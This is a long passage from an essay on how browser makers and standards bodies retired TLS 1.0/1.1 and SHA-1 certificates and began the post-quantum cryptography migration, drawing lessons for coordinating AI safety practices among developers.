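| Chrome | 0.5% used TLS 1.0 or 1.1 | Benjamin |
| Edge | Under 1% used TLS 1.0 or 1.1, on one day in September 2018 | Microsoft |
| Firefox | 0.1% used TLS 1.1 (Mozilla showed TLS 1.0 only in a graph), in a test version in August and September 2018 | Mozilla |
| Safari | Under 0.36% used TLS 1.0 or 1.1 | Apple |

Mozilla knew of no specific problem with TLS 1.0 that required immediate action, and Microsoft knew of no significant vulnerability in its own up-to-date implementations. Böck (2018), in the specialist newsletter *The end of TLS 1.0 and 1.1*, treated the seriousness of the flaws as open to debate. The companies were mostly retiring an old design that could not use modern algorithms, before somebody found a more serious flaw in it.

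Half a percent was enough to make Chrome's developers nervous. Rick Byers, who reviewed the proposal, called the figure "scary" and said that Chrome normally avoids "hopeful deprecations", in which a browser maker announces a removal and hopes that use will fall in time. Chrome had tried and so far failed to remove several other web features. Langley suggested that TLS was easier to change because the version depends on the server's software. There are only a few common TLS programs, so an operator usually just has to update one of them, whereas an obsolete web feature can be scattered through the code of millions of pages. Daniel Bratell of Opera supported the plan but was less hopeful. He reasoned that if a server still lacked TLS 1.2, nobody had properly upgraded it for five or ten years, and it wasn't obvious that anyone would in the next twelve months.

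Acting together mattered because browsers compete. If only Chrome had blocked a site, people would have opened it in Firefox and perhaps stayed there. Byers said that Chrome would have to reconsider if many users found they needed another browser to control their devices. Mike West, who approved the final removal, stressed the value of making the change at the same time as the other companies. They were in a similar position to a careful AI developer that will run a costly test if it is confident its rival will too. The browser makers had an advantage, though, because anyone can install a rival's browser and see within a minute whether it still accepts TLS 1.0.

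### From warning to refusal

The companies spent the next 17 months telling site operators about the removal. In May 2019, Mozilla's *TLS 1.0 and 1.1 Removal Update* reported that the company was scanning a list of the top million sites every week and publishing the names of those without TLS 1.2. Mozilla called this the "Carnage" list, and it had just over 8,000 sites on it. Chrome first put warnings in its developer tools, then displayed "Not Secure" in the address bar from version 79.

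The share of Chrome page loads that relied on the old versions fell from 0.68 percent in January 2019 to 0.3 percent a year later, according to *Intent to Remove* (Thompson, 2020). No browser had yet blocked these versions in its ordinary release, so the drop came from the announced deadline, the warnings, or upgrades that would have happened anyway. Peter Saint-Andre of Mozilla, who said of the operators, "We're just helping them along," had predicted in 2018 that existing trends would bring the figure below 0.5 percent.

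Some operators didn't respond to any of this. In March 2020 Netcraft, which scans far more than the top million sites, found over 850,000 websites that supported nothing newer than TLS 1.1. They included sites belonging to the telecoms company Huawei, South Africa's justice department and the California Tax Service Center. The British mobile network O2 used an old server only to redirect visitors to another address, where they would never have seen a warning.

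The pandemic then delayed the retirement. Firefox 74 came out on March 10, 2020 with TLS 1.0 and 1.1 disabled. On March 23 Mozilla switched them back on so that people could reach sites with critical information, as it explains in *It's the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2020). Google and Microsoft postponed the change in Chrome and Edge. Firefox 78 disabled the old versions again on June 30, and Chrome 84 and Edge 84 followed in July.

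Even then, the browser makers left ways around the block. Firefox had a button that turned the old versions back on for every site. Chrome let users click past its warning, which companies could turn off with a setting until May 2021. Chrome did not block the old versions completely until version 98, scheduled for February 2022, more than three years after the announcement. Microsoft was slower with Internet Explorer. In *Plan for change* (2020), Microsoft gave a date of September 8, 2020, which it later moved to spring 2021 at the earliest and then to September 20, 2022. It also stressed that it was only disabling the old versions by default and that organisations could turn them back on.

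### What the servers did

Server scans seem to contradict each other about what happened next because they measure different things. *Top 1 Million Analysis* (2026) reports the latest results from security researcher Scott Helme's crawler, which visits the top million sites and records the TLS version each connection uses. It counts a site as old only if the crawler and the site don't agree on a newer version. *Old TLS versions* (Kopriva, 2021) and *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024) instead use data from the search engine Shodan to count servers that still accept an old version, even if they also offer a new one.

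| Date | What the scan counted | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | Top sites where the crawler used TLS 1.0 | 512 | Helme |
| June 2026 | The same | 106 | Helme |
| March 2021 | Web servers that accept TLS 1.0 | 50.15% | Kopriva |
| December 2024 | Web servers that accept TLS 1.0 | About 22% | Kopriva |

Almost no popular sites are now limited to TLS 1.1 or older. Helme's crawler no longer ends up on TLS 1.1 anywhere, and only 106 of the 819,002 sites that responded in 2026 still had an old version as their best. But in March 2021, months after the browsers' change, half of all web servers still accepted TLS 1.0, almost the same share as six months earlier.

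The fall to 22 percent may also overstate the decline in support for TLS 1.0. Only about 44 percent of the addresses in the December 2024 data accepted TLS 1.2, so many of them can't have been normal secure websites. Half as many addresses still accepted TLS 1.0 as accepted TLS 1.2.

This pattern fits what the browsers checked. They blocked sites that lacked TLS 1.2, and operators added it. But the browsers never blocked a site for also accepting TLS 1.0, and Benjamin explicitly told operators they could keep both if they needed to serve old devices, which many did. TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols* reports that a study by the security company F5 found the top 100 sites were more likely to accept old versions than much less busy ones. The likely reason is that very large sites don't want to turn away customers with old phones.

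Servers that still accept the old version matter little to people with current browsers, because those browsers refuse to use that version. But an auditor checking whether servers had followed the IETF's rule would have found widespread non-compliance.

### How much was due to the browsers, and how much to the IETF

Microsoft had expected the IETF to formally deprecate TLS 1.0 and 1.1 before the end of 2018, but the IETF did so only in March 2021, about eight months after Chrome and Edge had made their change. It published Moriarty and Farrell's draft, originally named "diediedie", as RFC 8996. The earlier IETF guidance was that software "SHOULD NOT" use either version, which in the IETF's vocabulary allows exceptions for good reasons. RFC 8996 changed this to "MUST NOT", so a server that receives an offer of TLS 1.0 has to answer with an error and close the connection.

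The final RFC didn't cause the browsers' decision, and the browsers didn't cause all of the move to TLS 1.2. Most websites had moved before October 2018, when they could still have served every visitor without it. The browser makers dealt with the remaining sites, and I think Bratell's argument points to force as the main reason those sites upgraded. Operators who had ignored ten years of better standards and more than a year of warnings were unlikely to upgrade because of another document. Scans of the top million sites fit this explanation. Mozilla counted just over 8,000 without TLS 1.2 in May 2019, and Helme found 512 still on TLS 1.0 in June 2022, though the two crawlers' results may not be strictly comparable. But Helme gives much of the credit for recent progress to hosting companies and content delivery networks, which can upgrade thousands of sites by changing a default.

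The browsers' power also depended on the earlier voluntary change. If Google had blocked every site without TLS 1.2 in 2012, its users would have lost access to much of the web and switched to another browser. Browsers acted once the same step would affect few connections (one in 200 by 2018). Netcraft calls browsers the web's "gate-keepers", with a power to enact change that standards bodies lack. They had already used similar power over the companies that issue website certificates.

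The IETF's most important contribution was a replacement that operators could switch to. TLS 1.2 had been in use for ten years, and all the common server software included it. A site could add it without buying a new certificate or cutting off existing visitors. TLS 1.3 had taken years to write, but it was ready by August 2018 and made connections faster. Two months later, Firefox was using it for far more connections than TLS 1.0 and 1.1 combined. Without an accepted successor, the four companies would have had to agree on one among themselves before they could block the old versions.

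The IETF also supplied a reason for the change that didn't come from any of the competitors. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all cited its plans to deprecate the old versions in their announcements. The draft came from employees of the Center for Internet Security and Trinity College Dublin, not from browser makers, so an operator could hardly dismiss the change as Google's private preference. The unfinished draft was therefore useful more than two years before the IETF published it as an RFC, and judging the IETF's influence by the RFC's date alone would understate it.

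The influence also ran in the other direction. Moriarty and Farrell justify the deprecation partly by noting that government and industry rules already required people to avoid the old versions, and that a widely used software library planned to drop them. They describe the RFC as "additional justification" for developers who want to remove old code. This aim is modest but realistic. An engineer whose manager wants to keep TLS 1.0 for one important customer can now point to a rule, and an auditor can record a violation without arguing about cryptography.

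Cumulocity, which runs a platform for connected devices, cites RFC 8996 in its *Deprecation of TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, including the change from "SHOULD NOT" to "MUST NOT", and tells customers to reconfigure any device that still uses the old versions. The RFC also amended 84 earlier RFCs, including the specifications for fetching email and making internet phone calls, which a browser maker had no way to change.

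### Where no browser stands in the way

Household and office devices were a concern from the beginning. Saint-Andre asked in 2018 how many people use a browser to connect to them, and Harald Alvestrand, who wrote the IETF's mission statement, replied that everyone who has to configure one does. These devices often contain a small web server that the maker has stopped updating. Kopriva notes that some of the addresses in his 2024 count are settings pages for equipment such as home routers.

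Other devices never interact with a browser. A reader of Kopriva described a client's postal meter that stopped working after a firewall update because the firewall interfered with its TLS 1.0 connection. The reader made an exception for the meter, which was sensible because the client needed it to send mail. The same decision in thousands of offices keeps TLS 1.0 in use.

Moriarty and Farrell anticipated such cases. They acknowledge that a system following the RFC cannot communicate with equipment that lacks TLS 1.2. Although the RFC's prohibitions are worded as "MUST NOT", they leave operators to weigh the risks when deciding how quickly to comply. Outsiders may never notice what a company decides for its internal network. Netcraft found the old versions particularly common on internal services and little-visited sites, where browser warnings can go unseen for a long time.

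Email has no equivalent of the four browser makers either. In December 2024, about 30 percent of mail servers still accepted TLS 1.0 and 1.1, compared with about 22 percent of web servers. Refusing an old version can even make email less secure, because many mail servers send a message unencrypted if they can't encrypt it.

File-transfer servers have a similar problem. VPN Central's *Nearly 6 million internet-facing FTP servers remain exposed in 2026, Censys warns* (2026) reports a survey by the scanning company Censys that found 71 percent of the file-transfer servers still relying on TLS 1.0 and 1.1 were in Japan. Censys blames default settings for much of the exposure on file-transfer servers. Defaults have kept old protocols in use on these servers, although they helped to modernise popular websites.

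*Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025* (Kopriva, 2025) reports that a little over a million web servers still accepted SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS 1.0, in December 2025, ten years after the IETF deprecated it. Almost two million had accepted it that January.

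## How SHA-1 certificates were retired

Browser makers also forced out SHA-1, a weak algorithm used in the certificates that websites present to prove their identity. This case is a better test of whether force was needed than the move to TLS 1.2, which most websites had made before anyone threatened to block them. In early 2014, nine years after cryptographers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, 98 percent of certificates still relied on it. Once browser makers set firm deadlines, nearly all SHA-1 certificates were gone within three years.

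### How a collision becomes a forged certificate

A certificate states that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. A company called a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the site and then signs the certificate. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities and accepts a certificate if a chain of signatures leads back to one of them. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the most important lists. An authority that isn't on them would struggle to sell certificates, because browsers would show warnings to visitors to its customers' websites.

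The authority runs the certificate through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. It then signs the hash rather than the certificate itself. *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1* gives the example of *War and Peace*, which SHA-1 reduces to 40 characters. There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share one. Two files with the same hash are called a collision. SHA-1's output is 160 bits long, so finding a collision by trial and error should take about 2^80 attempts.

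An attacker who can find the right kind of collision more cheaply can forge a certificate in four steps:

1. The attacker prepares two certificates with the same hash. One is an ordinary certificate for a website the attacker owns, and the other makes the attacker a certificate authority.
2. A real authority signs the ordinary one.
3. The attacker copies the signature onto the other certificate, where it is equally valid because the hashes match.
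4. Browsers now accept the attacker as an authority, so the attacker can issue a certificate for any bank or email service.

Andrew Ayer, a software developer, explained in *I Don't Accept the Risk of SHA-1* (2015) that his site's newer certificate made it no safer, because an attacker could still forge a SHA-1 certificate in the site's name and browsers would accept it. Everyone remained exposed until certificate authorities stopped signing with SHA-1 and browsers stopped accepting it. An operator who upgraded early therefore went to some trouble for no private benefit, which makes SHA-1 a closer parallel to AI safety testing than TLS 1.2 is.

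### The warning from MD5

The industry had already seen this attack work on an older hash function, MD5. Researchers presented MD5 collisions in 2004, but six authorities were still using MD5 four years later. For *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) collected 30,000 certificates from authorities that Firefox trusted and found MD5 signatures on about 9,000. One authority, RapidSSL, had issued 97 percent of those.

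To build a collision, the team had to predict everything the authority would put in the certificate, including its serial number and the second it would be issued. RapidSSL made this easy because it issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the customer clicked "Ok" and numbered certificates in sequence. The researchers picked a number about a thousand ahead and spent a weekend computing the collision. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Finney, 2008) reports that they used 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. They then bought certificates until the counter reached their number. The result was a working authority certificate, which they backdated to 2004 so that a thief could do little with it.

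Even this didn't quickly end the use of MD5. Chrome could not drop it until December 2011 because too many products still depended on it. In 2012, investigators discovered that a state had used an MD5 collision to disguise spyware as a Windows update. Marc Stevens, who worked on the 2008 forgery, said in *CWI, Google announce first collision for Industry Security Standard SHA-1* (2017) that people should have learned from both episodes.

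### Nine years of advice

In February 2005, a NIST official still maintained that "SHA-1 is not broken" but thought it prudent to phase it out by 2010 (FCW, *Hashing out encryption*, 2005). Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) then described a way to find a collision in fewer than 2^69 operations, about 2,000 times fewer than trial and error requires. NIST (2006) accepted that the attack, which it then estimated would take 2^63 operations, was practical for a wealthy attacker. It told federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010 and move to SHA-2, a stronger family of hash functions. Its main worry was that many programs couldn't yet read SHA-2 signatures. According to Polk, NIST later kept 2010 as the recommended date but gave agencies until the end of 2013.

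In 2011, the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, issued a new rulebook that recommended using SHA-1 only until most browsers could handle its replacement.

Almost nobody stopped using SHA-1 when NIST banned it. Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014) found SHA-1 on more than 98 percent of certificates in use and 92 percent of those issued that year. A NIST supplier issued one of the new certificates for NIST's own website three weeks after the ban took effect. NIST replaced it the day after Netcraft published the article.

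Certificate authorities had a commercial reason to wait. In August 2014, Google's Ryan Sleevi wrote on a Chromium mailing list that any authority refusing to issue SHA-1 certificates was "just giving customers" to one that would. Some customers needed SHA-1 because Windows XP couldn't read SHA-2 certificates before Service Pack 3. But the main problem was competition, which an AI developer also faces when a rival skips a costly test, and a published recommendation had not solved it.

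### The browser makers set dates

In November 2013 Microsoft became the first to announce firm dates. Authorities on its list could not issue SHA-1 certificates after the start of 2016, and Windows would reject them a year later. Sleevi thought authorities weren't taking the plan seriously because Microsoft had left itself room to change it. Public records supported him. SHA-1 certificates that would still be valid in 2016 had risen from 9.6 percent to about 14 percent of all those Google had recorded since 2012.

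Sleevi proposed that Chrome start warning users well before the cut-off. Employees of several certificate authorities objected. One said that nobody had publicly broken SHA-1, and another that website operators would have too little time. Sleevi answered that some authorities were still arguing for a cut-off of 2020 or later, and that they had delayed the end of MD5 for years with similar arguments.

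Google went ahead, but in stages. Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) set out stronger warnings for certificates that expired later, which made long-lasting SHA-1 certificates the worst value for money when they had been the best. For certificates valid into 2017, Chrome 39 would put a yellow triangle on the padlock, Chrome 40 would remove the padlock, and Chrome 41 would show a red cross. Certificates expiring in 2016 would get only the triangle, and those expiring in 2015 would get no warning.

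The CA/Browser Forum followed six weeks later with *Ballot 118* (2014), which banned new SHA-1 certificates for websites from January 1, 2016. Twenty-seven members voted for it, and only the Japanese certificate authority SECOM voted against. The ballot's stated reason was that software makers had already announced they were dropping the algorithm. In *Ballot 118*, Mozilla's Markham (2014) said that a Forum requirement was "basically the same thing" as a browser requirement, because nearly every site has to work in current browsers.

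The ballot was still useful because it gave every authority the same last day for selling SHA-1 certificates, so none could win customers by continuing to sell them. But the browser makers felt free to require more than the ballot did. Yiu (2014) pointed out in *Ballot 118* that Microsoft's own policy used "must not" in two places where the ballot used only "should not".

SHA-2 certificates outnumbered SHA-1 ones by May 2015, according to Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using “insecure” SHA-1 algorithm* (2015). Chrome's warnings contributed to this, but so did Heartbleed, a serious bug disclosed in April 2014. It made operators replace around half a million certificates, and many authorities were already issuing SHA-2 by then. Netcraft also saw a slow increase in SHA-2 use after NIST's ban. Still, such a large change in 15 months is hard to explain without the browser makers'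 deadlines, given how little had happened in the previous nine years.

### Companies that wanted more time

In October 2015, less than three months before the deadline, Symantec proposed letting authorities issue SHA-1 certificates throughout 2016. It said a few very large customers couldn't finish moving off SHA-1 in time and that they accepted the risk. Ayer replied that the risk wasn't theirs to accept, because a forged certificate could impersonate anybody's site. That month, researchers estimated that a collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 in rented computing, about a tenth of what people had expected. Symantec withdrew the proposal.

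*CloudFlare and Facebook propose to delay SHA1 deprecation* (Böck, 2015) described another attempt to delay the ban, in December 2015. The two companies were concerned about people with old phones that couldn't read SHA-2. The ban took effect on schedule anyway.

The hardest requests came from payment companies. In February 2016, Worldpay discovered that it had forgotten to renew some certificates before the deadline. Without nine new SHA-1 certificates, more than 10,000 card terminals would stop working within days. Markham (2016), in *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance*, suggested allowing them on several conditions:

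- The certificates would last no more than 90 days, and Firefox would treat them as revoked.
- Symantec, which would issue them, had to record them in public logs and announce them to the Forum.
- Symantec's auditor had to confirm that it had issued no other SHA-1 certificates.

Ayer opposed this too, arguing that other companies would conclude they didn't need to take deadlines seriously. Another participant wanted Worldpay to buy its customers new terminals. Someone else replied that the nine certificates were a tiny risk compared with the large number of SHA-1 certificates that companies had legally bought in the last weeks of 2015. Mozilla granted the exception and asked other companies with the same problem to come forward.

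They did, and Ayer's prediction was at least partly right. In September 2016, First Data, a larger payment company, asked for certificates that would run until March 2017. It had told its customers about two deadlines, and 300,000 of them, a quarter of the total, had missed the second (Lamb, 2016, *SHA-1 exception First Data*). Mozilla would not go past December 31, citing moral hazard and fairness to other companies (Coclin, 2016, *SHA-1 exception request*). Symantec's representative complained that TSYS, a smaller competitor, had got until February. He eventually gave up on a later date because two of the four browser makers would not agree to one.

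### The collision arrives too late to matter much

By November 2016, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla had all scheduled a full rejection of SHA-1 certificates for early 2017 (InfoQ, 2016). On February 23, 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, published the first real SHA-1 collision. Google (2017) said it had taken about nine quintillion SHA-1 computations, or 6,500 years on a single processor followed by 110 years on a single graphics card. Nine quintillion is roughly 2^63, the figure NIST had given 11 years earlier. Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017), published the same day as the collision, announced that every copy of Firefox would reject SHA-1 from the next day.

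In the figures below, Netcraft counted certificates, while Mozilla counted connections, which gives busy sites more weight. The "over 50 percent" for 2015 comes from Softpedia's *Firefox 51 to show "Untrusted Connection" error for sites using digital certificates* (2016). The later Firefox shares come from Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) and its engineering page *SHA 1*. The price of the 2017 attack comes from TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*.

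| Date | Cost of a collision | Use of SHA-1 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2014 | $2.77 million (2012 estimate), falling to $700,000 by 2015 | Over 98% of certificates | Netcraft |
| 2015 | $75,000 to $120,000 (October estimate) | Over 50% of Firefox's encrypted traffic at one point, and nearly a million certificates in October | Softpedia, Netcraft |
| May 2016 | No new estimate | 3.5% in Firefox | Mozilla |
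| October 2016 | No new estimate | 0.8% in Firefox | Mozilla |
| Early 2017 | About $110,000 (actual attack) | 0.09% of Firefox connections | Mozilla, TLSeminar |

About 300,000 servers still had SHA-1 certificates at the end of the phase-out, many of them payment systems that browsers never visit. The 2017 collision could not have been used to forge a certificate, which requires a harder kind of collision in which the two files begin differently. Leurent and Peyrin (2020) produced one and used it to impersonate the owner of an email encryption key. By then, browsers had long stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates.

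SHA-1 signatures remained on some less visible intermediate certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026) gave certificate authorities until September 15, 2026 to revoke the last of them, 21 years after Wang and her colleagues' attack.

### How the Forum's rules bind anyone

The CA/Browser Forum is voluntary and has no legal power. It is closer to an industry club than to a consensus standards body, since only certificate authorities and the makers of browsers and similar software vote. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers, and more than half of the active members must take part. This resembles the stricter form of consensus that Mueller and Yoo suggest, in which each class of participant has to agree, but the Forum has no voting class for website operators or the public.

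The CA/Browser Forum's main rulebook, the Baseline Requirements, sets out how a certificate authority must check an applicant, which algorithms it may use and how quickly it must revoke a faulty certificate. Browser makers require authorities to follow these rules to stay on their lists of trusted authorities, and usually add rules of their own. They also require each authority to pay an independent auditor to examine it every year.

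Public certificate logs provide another check. Google engineers proposed them after the 2011 DigiNotar break-in, and the IETF published the design in 2013. An authority sends each new certificate to a log, which returns a signed receipt. Chrome has rejected new certificates without these receipts since 2018. The log links its entries by hashes, so its operator can't quietly delete one. Anyone can search the logs for certificates in their own site's name, or for any that break the rules.

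### What the auditors missed

Browser makers have removed several certificate authorities from their lists of trusted issuers. In three well-known cases, the authority had undergone regular audits, but the decisive evidence came from outside those audits.

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. In July 2011 a hacker broke in and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates. DigiNotar noticed but told neither the public nor the browser makers. In August, Chrome warned a user in Iran about a false certificate for Google's sites. Someone had been intercepting the traffic of around 300,000 people there. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found no antivirus software on critical servers, and a single weak password gave access to all of them. An auditor had certified the company anyway. Browser makers removed DigiNotar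 within days, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities. In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec had issued test certificates for Google's own sites without permission. In January 2017 Ayer used the logs to find more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years, while Symantec said that only 127 were faulty. Years of audits of Symantec and its partners had not stopped this. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, finishing in October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

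In June 2024, Google decided that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates because of six years of public incident reports and broken promises to improve. That spring, Entrust had been slow to revoke more than 26,000 certificates that broke the Forum's formatting rules. No one had used them in an attack, but Google doubted that Entrust would act quickly in a real emergency. The change took effect that November.

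An auditor usually works from samples and documents and is paid by the certificate authority. The logs let anyone examine every certificate, a check that an auditor of an AI developer could not currently rely on. But they would not have revealed DigiNotar's weak password, because they don't record how well an authority protects its systems.

Size also mattered. Removing DigiNotar affected few websites outside the Netherlands, but removing Symantec overnight would have broken a large part of the web, so Symantec got more than a year. Chrome continued to accept Entrust's existing certificates until they expired. The threat of removal is therefore weakest against the companies whose failures would do the most damage, although it was eventually enough for Symantec.

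### Certificates that last 47 days

SHA-1 took so long to retire partly because, until April 2015, certificate authorities could sell certificates valid for five years. Browsers could reject these certificates before they expired, but that would break sites whose owners had already paid for the remaining years.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) shortens the limit in steps. PostQuantum's *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates:

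| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
| --- | --- |
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

From the last date, an authority must also check again that the applicant controls the domain if its previous check is more than ten days old. Apple, which proposed the change, argued that the information in a certificate goes out of date, that browsers often fail to detect revoked certificates, and that shorter lifetimes would make it easier to replace a broken algorithm. Website operators will have to renew about eight times a year and will in practice need software to do it.

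In April 2025, 25 authorities voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against. All four browser makers that voted were in favour. In 2019, however, the authorities had voted down a limit of about a year. In February 2020 Apple announced that Safari would impose the limit regardless, and the other browser makers followed. The 2025 vote alone therefore doesn't show whether the authorities had come to agree with the browser makers or saw no point in being overruled again.

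### Why the rules worked, and whose rules they are

Few companies had to change. Sleevi counted about 12 organisations that had issued 92 percent of the SHA-1 certificates that would still be valid after 2015, so browser makers could put pressure on a dozen certificate authorities instead of a million website owners. Compliance was easy to verify because every certificate includes the name of its algorithm. An authority that ignored the ban risked its whole business. A replacement for SHA-1 was available, and many authorities would swap a certificate for free.

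Unlike the 2011 recommendation, the ban also removed the fear of losing customers to a less careful competitor. This supports the view that companies adopt this kind of safety measure when somebody can shut them out. As with TLS, the browser makers depended on a replacement they had not written, SHA-2, which NIST had published in 2001.

The record largely supports the objection that a handful of browser makers in effect dictate the rules. They announced the end of SHA-1 before the CA/Browser Forum voted on it, overrode the certificate authorities' vote on one-year certificates and decided which payment companies got more time. One applicant complained that competitors in a standards group should not be coordinating such decisions. In July 2026, the Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) passed with the votes of only two browser makers, Apple and Mozilla. Google also runs its own certificate authority,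 so it helps to police its competitors.

The authorities do have some influence, mostly over timing. Google softened its plan for SHA-1 warnings, and Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, regretted that the dates for shorter certificates had slipped since the first proposal. The browser makers generally used their power in the interest of web users, who are their customers and gain from better security. Most of the burden fell on website operators, who had no vote. If a browser maker's interests diverged from the public's, nothing in the Forum's rules would stop it from acting alone.

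## The move to post-quantum cryptography

SHA-1 stayed in use for a decade after researchers showed how to attack it. By contrast, companies have begun replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families of public-key algorithms behind almost every secure web connection, even though nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break them. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, are public-key algorithms that run on ordinary computers and that cryptographers expect to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

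Anyone who adopts these algorithms early spends money now to protect against a danger that may be decades away. AI developers would have to do the same for much safety work. Cryptographers have the advantage of knowing what the attack would look like, because the mathematician Peter Shor published the algorithm for it in 1994.

### Why recorded traffic is already at risk

Before a browser and a website can encrypt their traffic, they have to agree on a secret key over a line that others may be tapping. In X25519, a common elliptic-curve method, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each then combines its own number with the value it received, and both arrive at the same key. An eavesdropper who sees the two values cannot feasibly work out the secret numbers with today's computers, but a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would do it quickly.

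An intelligence agency can therefore store a whole conversation, including the opening exchange, and decrypt it once it has a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Upgrading the website later does not protect conversations the agency has already stored. The US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in a joint information sheet that attackers could target sensitive data now to decrypt it later, according to a summary by CSIAC, a US defence information centre.

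Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, expressed the timing problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years the migration will take, and z the years until somebody has a capable quantum computer. If x + y > z, some of the data will be exposed. A hospital that must keep records private for 20 years and needs eight years to migrate will have some records exposed if the computer arrives within 28 years.

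Replacing digital signatures is less urgent, because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery and can't impersonate a website in a conversation that has already ended. The exception is long-lived equipment. If a manufacturer builds a signature-checking key into a power-station controller that will run for 25 years, a future forger could install malicious software on the controller.

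### Using two algorithms at once

The new algorithms have had less scrutiny than the old ones, so switching to them carries a risk of its own. A hybrid key exchange avoids having to bet on either. In the version that Chrome uses, X25519MLKEM768, the two sides go through two exchanges together:

1. The browser sends an X25519 value of 32 bytes and a public key of 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM, the post-quantum algorithm.
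2. The server answers with its own X25519 value. It also uses the ML-KEM key to lock up a second secret, in a message of 1,088 bytes that only the browser can open.
3. Both sides now hold two secrets. They join them end to end and derive the encryption keys from the result.

An attacker who can compute only one of the two secrets still can't derive the keys. The connection stays private if X25519 holds or if ML-KEM holds. (Participants at the IETF have fought over whether to standardise ML-KEM on its own as well.)

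The hybrid method adds about 2,300 bytes to each connection and takes very little computing time. The browser's opening message no longer fits in one network packet, which some badly written server software mishandled, but most servers worked. A server that doesn't support the hybrid method uses the old one, as servers did with old versions of TLS. A browser maker could therefore turn it on without cutting its users off from most of the web.

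### NIST's competition and the late break of SIKE

In December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to submit post-quantum algorithms. NIST judged the entries itself, so this was not a consensus process in the IETF's sense, but the review was open. Each team had to publish its design and working code, and other cryptographers, including rival teams, tried to break them. NIST accepted 69 submissions into the first round, advanced 26 to a second round in 2019, and narrowed these to seven finalists and eight alternates in 2020.

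Researchers broke some algorithms late in the selection process. In February 2022, Ward Beullens of IBM broke Rainbow, a signature scheme that was one of the finalists, with a weekend of computing on a laptop. That July, NIST chose four algorithms to standardise and kept four others under study, including a key-exchange scheme called SIKE. Within a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken SIKE.

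SIKE was attractive because its keys were very short. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a secret path from one elliptic curve to another. For the exchange to work, each side also had to reveal where its path sent certain points on the curve. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to show that the path can be computed from this information. Their program recovered a key for the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

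Public review caught the flaw in SIKE before NIST had standardised the algorithm, but this was arguably a narrow escape. Cryptographers had known the underlying design since 2011, and the attack relied on a theorem that was 25 years old. Years without a successful attack had shown only that nobody with the right mathematics had looked. SIKE was not an isolated case. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, said every round had removed at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws.

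In 2019, Google and Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for millions of sites, tried the hybrid method on real Chrome connections. They paired SIKE with X25519, so breaking SIKE alone does not expose those connections.

NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, almost eight years after the call. CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026) lists them as ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

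ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices. Roughly speaking, ML-KEM hides a secret in a large set of linear equations. Anyone could solve enough exact equations with school algebra, but ML-KEM adds a small random error to each one, and nobody knows a fast way to recover the unknowns from the result, even with a quantum computer. To keep the keys short, its designers made the coefficients follow a repeating pattern, which might one day help an attacker. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers trust more, but its signatures take up at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Johnson reports that NIST backed more than one approach so that a single discovery could not break them all.

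### Who has switched, and who pays

Adoption varies widely across the internet. The two web figures below are more than a year old, so current figures are probably higher.

| Where | How far it has got | Who has to act | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key exchange with browsers | Over half of human web traffic to Cloudflare (October 2025) | A few browser makers and large hosting networks | The same companies, and not much |
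| Website servers | Fewer than one in ten of the top million sites (F5, June 2025) | Each operator or its hosting company | The operator, usually through a software update |
| Website certificates | Browser support still in preparation | Certificate authorities and browser makers, then every site | Everyone, in longer messages on each connection |
| US government systems | Plans and purchasing rules, with dates from 2027 to 2035 | Agencies and their suppliers | Taxpayers |
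| Embedded equipment | No reliable count | Manufacturers, then owners | The owner, who may have to replace the hardware |

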